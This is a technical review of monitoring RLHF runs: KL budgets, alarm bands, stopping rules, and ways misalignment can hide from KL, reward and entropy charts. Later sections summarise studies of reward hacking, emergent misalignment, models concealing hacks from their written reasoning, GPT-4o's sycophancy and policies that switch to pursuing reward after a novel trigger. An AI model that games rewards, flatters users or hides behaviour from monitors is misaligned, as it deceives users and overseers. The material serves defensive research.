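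The lower end of the range, 17 nats in this example, is a sensible KL budget. Stopping there gives up less than 1% of the largest possible gain because the RL curve is so flat near its peak. Even a budget of 11 nats would give up only about 4%.

The fitted range accounts for noise in the scores but not for differences between runs. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), a paper on an alternative to PPO, plots final reward against final KL for runs with different penalties. The points show no steady trend, which the researchers attribute to considerable statistical noise in training. Two or three pilot runs with different seeds would show how far the peak moves. If the peaks differ by more than the fitted range, the budget should be based on the one at the lowest KL.

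Running the pilot on a smaller model would take less compute. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a small model to choose settings such as the learning rate for a larger one from the same family. This works as long as the small model ranks the settings correctly. But a KL budget is an absolute value, and the Pythia results suggest that it may not carry over to a larger model.

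### What more preference data allows

A new reward model needs a new pilot, but the theorem from Aouad and colleagues helps estimate roughly where the peak will be. In the theorem, the budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 (ln 10) more nats per response. If 30,000 comparisons supported a budget of 17 nats, 300,000 might support about 19.

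This can guide scaling but can't replace the pilot, because it predicts only how the budget changes. The budget's actual level depends on p, the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt, and nobody knows p for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the theorem's data limit is 13.3 nats if p is 1 and 8.7 nats if p is 0.01.

Even the 2.3 nats are uncertain, because they come from the upper bound on what any policy could gain. The gain the researchers prove achievable depends on log(p·√(2M)), which grows half as fast, so ten times the data would add only 1.15 nats. Their experiments also did not include PPO. In the pilot example, the correction is smaller than the uncertainty about the peak.

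### Holding KL at a target

Developers can stop a run when it reaches the budget, or they can adjust β during training to hold KL there. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β in some experiments to make runs with different seeds comparable. Their controller compares the measured KL with the target and updates β as follows:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

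The clip function replaces values outside the two limits with the nearer limit. If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9 nats, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips this to 0.2, so a β of 0.100 rises by 2% to 0.102. With a KL of 6.6 nats, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1%.

Because β changes by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. This keeps one noisy KL reading from disturbing the run, but it also makes the controller slow to respond. If KL has been above the target for a long time, β can become large and stay large after KL has started to fall. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a problem of this kind in an ablation, where the reward in a PPO run with an adaptive controller began to drop midway. The paper attributes the drop to a large deviation from the original policy, which made the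 KL term dominate the reward. A controller also doesn't guarantee that KL stays near the target. The multi-style runs used one, and the researchers still needed their cut-off of 20.

Holding KL at a target also makes it less useful as a warning. A flat KL chart then shows that the controller works, however much it has to adjust the penalty. The policy can keep changing while its KL from the reference stays the same. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with an estimate of the best possible reward at each KL. They found a significant gap after the usual amount of training, and more training largely closed it. Reward at a given KL therefore depends on how long the policy has trained, and the KL chart doesn't show whether the extra reward reflects better outputs.

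Some of the lost information appears in β. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, β equals the additional proxy reward that one more nat of KL would bring. If β rises while KL stays constant, additional KL would bring more reward than before, perhaps because the policy has found a hack. A real policy follows this relation only loosely, and the controller's delay can also make β rise, so a rise is a reason to look at samples. Because β changes, the penalised reward (score minus β times KL) is no longer comparable between steps.

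### Normal bands for entropy, reward spread and length

Entropy, reward spread and response length have no peak to fit, so their limits have to come from earlier runs that had good held-out scores. For each stage of training, one can calculate the metric's mean and standard deviation across these runs and use them to set a band around the mean. The earlier runs need to have the same kind of task and model as the run being monitored. Token entropy started at 0.188 nats in Verma's search agent but was about 1.2 nats in the policy that wrote its own rubrics, so a limit from either run would be useless for the other.

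A common choice is to set the thresholds three standard deviations above and below the mean. If the readings follow a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, only 0.27% of them fall outside. With only five earlier runs, the mean and standard deviation are rough estimates, and a sixth sound run would fall outside about 5% of the time at any given step. To bring that back to 0.27%, the thresholds would have to be about seven standard deviations from the mean, which would miss most real problems. More runs make the thresholds more reliable, as does combining estimates of the spread from neighbouring stages if the spread changes slowly.

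The bands also need to change during training, because entropy usually falls in a healthy RLVR run. A single band for the whole run would be either too wide at the start or too narrow at the end.

### How many false alarms to expect

Even perfectly calibrated lines produce false alarms, because a run has so many readings. Suppose a developer watches four independent charts for 1,000 steps, with normally distributed readings and lines at three standard deviations on both sides. The expected number of false alarms is

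4 · 1,000 · 0.0027 ≈ 11

This is about one every 93 steps in a run with nothing wrong. People who investigate 11 harmless alarms may well ignore the twelfth.

A persistence rule, which requires several abnormal readings in a row, reduces the number of false alarms. If two successive readings on the same chart must fall outside the lines, the expected number in 1,000 steps falls to about 0.03. This figure assumes that successive readings are independent, but in training they are correlated because the policy changes little between steps. With a correlation of 0.9, about 45% of readings outside the lines are followed by another on the same side, so the run would contain about five such pairs. The rule works better on averages over blocks of, say, 20 steps, with the band recalculated for those averages.

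Waiting for a signal to persist for two blocks of 20 steps takes 40 steps, but entropy in one of Verma's runs collapsed in about 30. A second pair of lines further out can catch such failures from a single reading. If readings were normally distributed, lines at five standard deviations on four charts would give about one false alarm in 400 runs of 1,000 steps. Real readings have more extreme values, so the true rate is higher, and earlier runs are the best way to estimate it.

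### Stopping when the held-out score falls

A fall in the held-out score is more direct evidence of overoptimisation than reaching a KL limit. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) proposes stopping a run after two successive declines in this score and keeping the best checkpoint. The paper tests this rule in a simulator of a shared computing cluster, with no language models. The held-out score peaked and then declined in 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs, and rose to the end in the other 40%.

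| Stopping rule | Hacking runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two successive declines in held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

The fixed rule saved the most computing time, so it would have ranked first if judged on savings alone. The held-out rule almost never fired when it required four or more declines. The simulator evaluated each job every 15% of its length, and scores peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through, which left time for at most three more evaluations. A rule that waits for repeated declines therefore needs evaluations frequent enough for it to fire before the run ends.

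These results probably overstate how well the rule would tell good runs from bad ones in real training, because healthy scores in the simulator kept rising. In practice, a good run levels off. If the true score is constant and only noise remains, any three successive evaluations have a one-in-six chance of descending, and the rule would stop 77% of such runs within ten evaluations. Stopping does little harm if the policy has finished learning, but it forfeits later improvement if the plateau is temporary. Requiring the total decline to exceed two standard errors of the difference between the scores makes such stops less common.

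*Critical-State RL* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, compares stopping on the true reward with stopping on the proxy in a small mathematical example. The true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the proxy keeps rising. Over 400 noisy repetitions, a rule with a patience of four evaluations stopped at step 9.2 on average when it used the true reward, and at step 19.0 when it used the proxy. The true reward was 0.560 in the first case and 0.547 in the second. The proxy rule did fairly well only because the proxy levels off in this example, so noise soon produces evaluations without improvement. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy kept climbing, and the same rule could have let the run continue far past the peak in true reward.

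### Explicit rules on training metrics

Chen and colleagues stop hyperparameter trials early using metrics that the training code already logs. A trial ends if KL grows by more than a set fraction per step for k steps in a row, if the training reward falls by more than a set fraction for k steps, or if the reward stays at zero for k steps. They used GRPO on questions with known answers and chose strict thresholds to avoid stopping promising trials. In their ablation, removing early stopping lowered accuracy from 88.17% to 86.35%, presumably because the search could try fewer settings in the same time.

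These rules are useful for abandoning unstable trials, but they don't enforce a KL budget. Early in a run, KL is so close to zero that it can rise by half without harm. Later, growth of 2% per step might never trigger the KL rule, even though it multiplies KL by more than 50 in 200 steps. The reward rules can't detect hacking, because hacking raises the reward.

A rule for hacking has to compare the reward with some other measure of success. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, use such a comparison to check reward functions written by a language model. They trained small PPO agents on grid-world puzzles and simulated robots, and make no claim about RLHF. After a short trial run, three rules can send a warning back to the language model:

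- **Possible hacking:** the mean reward is above 0.5, but the agent completes fewer than 20% of its tasks.
- **Possibly too little guidance:** the mean reward and the success rate are both below 0.1.
- **Possible plateau:** the success rate has improved by less than 5% after more than 1,000 episodes.

The first rule is meant for cases like one in which the reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed only about 5% of its tasks.

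Wang and colleagues call the first rule an operational heuristic and say that it doesn't prove reward hacking. Their tests show why. On a puzzle called KeyCorridor, removing the rule raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, which suggests that false alarms had led the language model to revise reward functions that worked. Changing the reward threshold had opposite effects on two puzzles:

| Reward threshold | Success on DoorKey-8×8 | Success on KeyCorridor |
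|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.2% | 53.2% |
| 1.0 | 98.6% | 48.2% |

With at most five runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 48 points, even these trends may be noise. The trial runs lasted only 500 episodes, too few for the plateau rule to trigger, so the gap between 71% success on KeyCorridor with the rule and 18% without it was noise.

The hacking rule failed on simulated walking and running tasks, which have no success criterion. The code recorded a success rate of zero while the mean reward was around 2,000, so the alarm went off in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. A similar error could occur in RLHF if an evaluation crashes and the code logs its missing score as zero.

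The form of the hacking rule is worth keeping for RLHF if a held-out score replaces the success rate, but the thresholds are not. Before the main run, developers can replay old logs through each rule to check that it triggers on known failures but not on sound runs.

### Deciding in advance what each alarm triggers

A response chosen during the run is easy to bend, because a rising reward gives everyone a reason to explain an alarm away. A written plan avoids this. For the run with a budget of 17 nats, it might look like this:

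| Alarm | Response |
|---|---|
| Entropy, reward spread or length outside its band for two successive blocks | Read 20 rollouts from before the change and 20 from after it |
| Proxy reward jumps, or the rollouts look odd | Run the held-out evaluator immediately |
| KL reaches 12 nats | Run the held-out evaluator twice as often |
| KL reaches 17 nats, k1 stays negative, or gradients become undefined | Pause the run |
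| Held-out score is more than two standard errors of the difference below its best value in two successive evaluations | Roll back to the best checkpoint |

A threshold can allow more false alarms when the action it triggers is quick and doesn't disrupt training. Spending ten minutes reading samples after each of eleven false alarms takes less than two hours in total, while eleven unnecessary rollbacks could ruin the run. Reading is also a good first step because, as Hugging Face points out, faults such as responses cut off too early are hard to see in metrics but obvious in the text.

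The rollback rule requires two consecutive evaluations partly because the best score so far is usually too high by chance. Among ten equally good checkpoints, the highest measured score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high. A later checkpoint of the same quality would fall below the rollback threshold roughly 10% of the time, but only about 1% of the time twice in a row. For the same reason, the chosen checkpoint needs a final evaluation on new prompts before anyone reports its score.

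A rollback only helps if something changes before training resumes. The same policy trained on the same reward will probably learn the same hack again, and Verma's search agent collapsed a second time after only its length limit had changed. The plan should also state what to do next, such as correcting the reward, collecting comparisons on the policy's recent responses, or ending the run at the restored checkpoint.

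## Misaligned behaviour that leaves KL, reward and entropy unremarkable

An alert threshold can only catch misaligned behaviour that changes a monitored metric. Gao and colleagues warn that a very small, targeted change to a policy could substantially alter its behaviour while keeping KL small. KL to the reference measures how much probability has moved, so it doesn't show whether the outputs that became more likely are harmful.

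### What a rare behaviour costs in KL

Suppose the reference shows some behaviour, such as hiding a security flaw in the code it writes, with probability q, and the trained policy shows it with frequency f. If the policy changes in no other way, its KL per response is

KL = f · log(f/q) + (1 − f) · log((1 − f)/(1 − q))

No policy with the same f can have a lower KL. If q is one in a million and f is 1%, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010, so the total is about 0.08 nats per response. The table gives the KL for other values.

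| Probability under the reference | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.37 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 20.7 |

The KL divergence from a behaviour grows roughly in proportion to how often the policy shows it, but only with the logarithm of how rare it used to be. If the policy now shows a behaviour 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.07 nats higher when that behaviour was originally a thousand times rarer.

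The policy can also show the one-in-a-million behaviour every time on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. KL then rises by 13.8 nats on the prompts that trigger it, but by 0.014 nats per response averaged over all prompts.

Neither change would stand out in a log. In the film-review experiment described earlier, the k1 estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats after averaging over 512 prompts, twice the size of the first change. A batch of 512 prompts has a 60% chance of containing none of the prompts affected by the second change.

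Entropy and reward barely move either. If the reference model has 0.3 nats of entropy per token and responses are 500 tokens long, a policy that writes one fixed text 1% of the time lowers token entropy to about 0.297 nats. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.05, a behaviour needs to score only 0.46 points more than the alternatives to rise from one in a million responses to 1%. This raises the mean reward by less than 0.005 points.

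Training can directly reinforce a behaviour only if the policy produces it, and a run of 1,000 steps with 512 rollouts each has only a 40% chance of producing a one-in-a-million response even once. But rewarding one behaviour can also make another more common, even if the policy never showed the other during training, because the same parameters produce every response. The experiments on emergent misalignment below are examples.

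### Heavy-tailed errors make reward cheap

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether limiting KL can guarantee a good outcome when the reward is wrong. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. The answer depends on how often the reference model produces responses with extreme errors.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose a policy raises the probability of rewards above t to 10/t and otherwise matches the reference. Its mean reward rises by at least about 10 points, because rewards above t now contribute at least t × 10/t = 10 to the mean. The table gives the KL of this policy for a heavy tail, where the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

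| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy-tailed reward, the KL divergence needed for the same 10-point gain approaches zero as the policy aims for rarer and more extreme rewards. The KL divergence is roughly the frequency with which the policy produces rewards of size t, which is 10/t, times the logarithm of how rare such rewards were under the reference policy. With the heavy tail, that logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the product shrinks to zero. With the light tail, it grows in proportion to t and cancels the decrease in frequency. Even the most efficient policy needs a KL divergence of 7.6 nats to gain 10 points from this light-tailed reward.

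The paper's first theorem proves that for any heavy-tailed reward and any target mean, some policy reaches that mean reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. A further theorem extends this to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If utility is light-tailed, it can't rise much at a tiny KL, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while utility gets no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

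The result doesn't follow if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. If utility also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. Selecting for a high total then selects for utility as well as error.

Independence matters here, because if the error only averages zero at every level of utility, selecting harder for proxy reward can stop raising utility. In an example adapted from the paper, utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy adds normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, but only to responses whose utility lies between −1 and 1. The very highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from responses that received error, so average utility levels off at about 1 as selection gets harder.

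These proofs show that such policies exist, but training may not reach them. Kwa and colleagues say that depends on the dynamics of training. A policy can't learn from a reward that its rollouts never earn, so ordinary RL is unlikely to produce the bottom row of the table. They are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, where making a rare hack more extreme raises the reward without adding KL, and the policy may give up quality on its other responses for that gain. They argue this from a toy model and don't prove it.

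The proxy reward would look unusual in such a run. A gain of 10 points at 0.02 nats far exceeds what light-tailed rewards allow, so plotting reward against √KL, as described earlier, would reveal it. The highest score in each batch would also jump whenever a hack appeared. Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, and pass-or-fail rewards in RLVR already have such a range. But clipping is a problem when extreme outcomes matter. In the paper's example, it would make a trading agent insensitive to very large gains and losses.

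### Tests of open reward models

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling.

The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

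Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly, using a method designed for attacks on language models. The best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, whereas the theorem describes a large gain in reward at a small KL.

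The tests support light tails for two fairly small reward models. They can't rule out sequences that the search missed, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that the error is light-tailed too. The tests also don't show that these models are safe to optimise. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall under heavy optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and that responses with large errors tend to have low utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

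### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

A policy can stay close to the reference at every step and still produce a very different result after many steps. Suppose an agent raises or lowers some quantity by one unit at each step. The reference raises it half the time, and the trained policy raises it 60% of the time. KL per action is only 0.02 nats. After 100 steps, the average result has moved by 20 units, which is two standard deviations of the reference's results. After 1,000 steps, it has moved by 200 units, more than six standard deviations.

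Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe this effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy gives insulin, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the insulin's cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy has similar action probabilities to it, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

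They propose comparing *occupancy measures*, the distributions of the states each policy reaches and the actions it takes there. A separate network estimates the divergence between these distributions by learning to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The researchers tried each kind of penalty at several strengths and reported the median true reward over five runs at the best strength. Higher is better in both columns.

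| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no RL | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Penalty on KL between actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Penalty on KL between occupancy measures | −48.9 | same as above |
| True reward | −43.4 | not tested |

The action-level penalty prevented the disaster in glucose control, but the policy ended no better than the reference. With the occupancy penalty, the policy achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. Both results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, and a developer wouldn't have it.

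In the RLHF column, the two kinds of divergence are the same because a single response to a prompt is the whole episode. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. When monitoring such agents, KL summed over the episode is more informative than KL per action. In the example above, the sum reaches 2 nats after 100 steps and 20 after 1,000, which at least shows that small per-action divergences have accumulated.

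### A reference that only imitates

A small KL is reassuring only if the reference can be trusted. Most references are predictive models of human text, and a careful predictor doesn't give zero probability to things the people who wrote the text would never do. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a certain file, but a model trained to imitate them gives deletion a probability of 0.5% because it has too little evidence to rule it out. A policy that deletes the file 0.5% of the time has a KL of zero to the imitator and an infinite KL to the person.

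Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this gap can be severe for an idealised imitator. The imitator assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the trusted behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. Each program has a variant that acts identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues reward by any means. Both fit the past data equally well, so the imitator has to give the variant some weight. If the switch takes Δ extra bits of code, the variant's weight is lower by a factor of 2^Δ.

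A policy that makes this switch therefore has a KL of at most about Δ · log 2 nats over its whole lifetime. If Δ is 100 bits, that is 69 nats, or 0.0007 nats per token over 100,000 tokens. More data from the trusted person hardly helps, because it only forces the triggering event to be more complex, and the complexity of the simplest new event grows extremely slowly with more data.

The theorem assumes an agent capable enough to find such a strategy, and the paper says that today's systems are too weak to show the failure in this form. In its experiment, which used Mixtral-8x7B as the imitator, the RL policy still exploited the imitator's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviours. The paper calls the results bad but not catastrophic. The remedy it suggests is a reference model that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet build one at a practical scale.

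### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

Training a language model on a narrow task can also cause misconduct on unrelated prompts, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on requests for code and for health, legal and car-maintenance advice. One grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. They then tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

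Reward levelled off near its maximum in all but one of these runs, whichever grader the run used. The models trained on inaccurate answers became increasingly misaligned as training went on, so a smooth reward curve did not show whether a model was becoming misaligned. Later checkpoints also became more incoherent, so someone reading the rollouts might eventually have noticed trouble. The researchers evaluated the last checkpoint that was still mostly coherent.

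No developer would deliberately reward bad advice, so this experiment shows what a badly wrong grader can do, not how often ordinary reward hacking has the same effect. In the same paper, models that reward hacked on real coding tasks deceived and sabotaged oversight more, but did not become broadly misaligned.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a broader effect when they trained language models in coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. Models that learned to cheat on the tests then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

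In 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They used RLVR to train the models on competitive programming problems selected to be hard, with three known ways to make a wrong program pass, such as exiting before the tests ran. In the first setting, the prompt described these hacks and told the model not to use them. The researchers varied β from 0 to 0.02, and up to 0.1 for one model.

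All the models learned to hack at most values of β, and they learned faster when β was lower. The KL penalty's effect on wider misalignment was less clear. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average misalignment rate across the evaluations was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with a different style of prompt, it was 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% at β = 0.1. These are individual runs, so the second difference may be partly chance. The sweep also varied only the strength of the penalty, which doesn't determine how far a policy moves.

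Misalignment rates varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. In a second setting, the model learned about the hacks from about 70,000 synthetic documents before RL, and β was 0. One run of the smaller Olmo model had an average misalignment rate of 12.8%, but its rate on a test called Frame Colleague was 65%. A second run with a different seed reached 39% on that test. Neither run exceeded 10% on the other three tests used.

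The replication supports a weaker conclusion than the original. Reward hacking appeared consistently in the first setting, but misalignment did not, and some models showed hardly any. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in comparison runs with the hacks disabled, so hacking may not explain all of the model's increase in misalignment. A UK AISI follow-up in June 2026, with more seeds, found that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack but revealed it less in their written reasoning. This difference appeared in KL only after the researchers separated reasoning tokens from code.

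### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

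The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, offline evaluations generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, and it chose to trust the favourable results over the testers' impressions.

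The account gives a real example of two scores that share an error, because users who like being agreed with give a thumbs-up during training and prefer the same model in a live test. It doesn't mention KL or entropy, so we can't tell from it how those charts looked. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to the process and committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

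### What a limit on KL does guarantee

KL is still useful because the formula for rare behaviour also gives an upper limit on its frequency. If the true KL is at most 0.01 nats per response, a behaviour with a reference probability of one in a million can't occur in more than about 0.16% of responses. Cohen and colleagues argue for KL in general because a tight limit keeps outcomes unlikely if they are very unlikely under the reference. They argue that alternatives can be much worse. Total variation distance, for example, measures only how much probability has moved, so moving 1% to something the reference would never do gives a distance of just 0.01, while KL becomes infinite.

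The ceiling is loose at the KL values that RLHF runs usually reach. With a budget of 17 nats per response, as in the earlier pilot example, a policy can adopt a behaviour on every prompt if the reference showed it in at least 1 in 24 million responses. The ceiling also holds only for the true KL averaged over the prompts in question. A sampled estimate can miss rare events, and an average over training prompts doesn't limit KL on other prompts.

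A low KL is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, but a high KL is still a good reason to investigate. Large drift allows many more behaviours to become common and takes the policy away from the responses on which developers checked the reward. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the run without a penalty ended far below the reference's true reward, while the run with a well-chosen penalty ended slightly above it.

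### Which gaps finer measurement can close

Some failures are hidden only because the chart shows an average. If KL is 13.8 nats higher on one prompt in a thousand, a list of the prompts with the highest KL can reveal it. For example, if KL on ordinary prompts averages 5 nats with a standard deviation of 2, an affected prompt has a KL of almost 19 nats, about seven standard deviations above the mean. A random sample of about 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including one. If a behaviour instead occurs in 1% of responses to every prompt, about 300 responses give the same chance of including at least one example.

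A divergence that gives more weight to large probability ratios can also help, but only if the policy has otherwise hardly moved. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the χ² (chi-squared) divergence to KL because its penalty grows exponentially with the log-ratio, while KL's grows linearly. Raising a behaviour from one in a million to 1% gives a χ² divergence of about 100, compared with a KL of 0.08 nats. But χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, so a policy that has drifted by 10 nats in harmless ways already has a χ² above 22,000, and the rare behaviour would not stand out.

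Other failures stay hidden no matter how finely one breaks down KL, reward and entropy. Suppose a medical question has a correct answer and a dangerous one, each with a probability of 10% under the reference and the same proxy reward. A policy that raises the correct answer to 50% has exactly the same KL, entropy and reward as one that raises the dangerous answer to 50%. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking calls this compression, in which an evaluator gives very different behaviours the same score. As with the copied hints in the digit-replacement task, only information from outside the log can distinguish the two policies, such as a test for the specific fault or a detector that uses the model's internal activations.

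The log also omits prompts that training never uses. If the reference model had shown the misconduct in the Frame Colleague test 0.1% of the time, a rise to 65% would mean a KL of at least 3.8 nats per response on that test's prompts, but a KL chart computed on programming problems would not include it. Measuring KL on a fixed set of unrelated prompts would show that the policy had changed on them, but someone would still have to read the responses to learn how.

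## Checks that examine outputs and internal representations

Besides charting KL divergence, reward and entropy, developers can break KL down by prompt and token, examine how a reward model represents responses, alter responses to see whether the score changes accordingly, or look for signs of reward hacking in the policy's internal computations.

### KL by prompt group and token

This check stores each token's log-probability under both models, as well as the mean KL. For 512 responses of 500 tokens each, these values take up about 2 MB per step.

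To break KL down by prompt group, developers label each prompt by topic, language or source, then average KL per response within each group. Suppose an evaluation uses 1,000 prompts in 20 equal groups, and mean KL rises by 3 nats in one group. In the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues, the k1 estimate for a single response had a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats. With that much noise, the overall mean rises by 0.15 nats, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The affected group's mean rises by almost six of its own standard errors.

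Watching 20 groups also causes more false alarms. With limits at two standard errors, at least one of 20 unchanged groups would cross its limit in 61% of evaluations. At three standard errors, this falls to 5%. Each group needs its own baseline from earlier checkpoints or runs, because training is meant to change the answers to some prompts more than others.

Sorting responses by their total log-ratio can find a rare fault that affects all groups equally. If a behaviour rises from one in a million responses to 1%, mean KL barely moves, but the total for each response that shows it rises by about 9.2 nats. A batch of 512 contains about five such responses. If ordinary responses average 5 nats with a standard deviation of 3.6, about four of the five will be among the 20 with the highest totals. A random sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including any of them. Longer responses usually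 have noisier totals, which makes sorting less effective. With a standard deviation of 10 nats, only about one of the five would reach the top 20.

The tokens that contribute most to a response's KL are the most useful to inspect. A token with a probability of 0.9 under the policy and 0.001 under the reference contributes 6.8 nats. It might begin a stock phrase or a command that stops a test early. Summing each token's contributions over the batch shows how much of the drift comes from a single habit. If 400 of 512 responses open with "Great", at 2.2 nats each, and mean KL is 10 nats per response, that word accounts for 17% of the total.

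Large negative contributions can reveal a bug. If the policy generated the text, on average no more than about 45 tokens in a million can have a log-ratio below −10, because the policy rarely samples tokens that it gives so little probability. A much higher rate suggests a mismatch between the sampler and the scored policy, or tokens that the code should have masked.

These figures are calculations, and detection rates in a real run could be much lower. The method works poorly for a hack that was already common. In the digit-replacement task, for example, each copied hint would need only about 0.9 extra nats. Someone also has to read the responses that the sorting finds.

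### Outliers in the reward model's representation

A reward model converts a response into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then reduces that vector to a score. Responses with the same score can have very different vectors. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use these vectors to detect reward hacking. They train a reward model, InfoRM, to keep the information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest.

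Before RL, the starting model writes a set of responses, and the code computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their InfoRM vectors. During training, it measures how far the vector s of each new response lies from that mean, using the squared *Mahalanobis distance*:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This distance accounts for how much the vectors normally vary in each direction. Suppose they have two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 0.5 from the mean along the first coordinate has a D² of 0.25, while one 0.5 away along the second has a D² of 25. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, straight-line distance was much worse at separating hacked responses from normal ones.

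If the starting model's vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. The code can then calculate a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting model would have a D² at least this large. The p-values in the example are 0.88 and 0.000004. The metric to log is the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01, which the paper calls MOP.

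If the vectors are Gaussian, about 1% of the starting model's own responses count as outliers, so the baseline is 1%. Real vectors may not be Gaussian. The method brings them closer to Gaussian by keeping only those inside a region of high probability, but removing extreme values makes the normal spread look too small. In one dimension, discarding everything beyond two standard deviations would raise the share of ordinary responses counted as outliers from 1% to 2.3%. The method also transforms the vectors beforehand in a way that makes hacked responses stand out more. A safer baseline is the outlier share in a fresh, unfiltered set of responses from the starting model.

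The tests covered 15 datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. During PPO training against a standard reward model, the outlier share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 also rated the policies' responses as worse late in training. Hacked responses lay far from the starting model's responses, while the trained policies' other responses stayed close to the starting model's. This suggests that ordinary improvement doesn't necessarily raise the outlier share.

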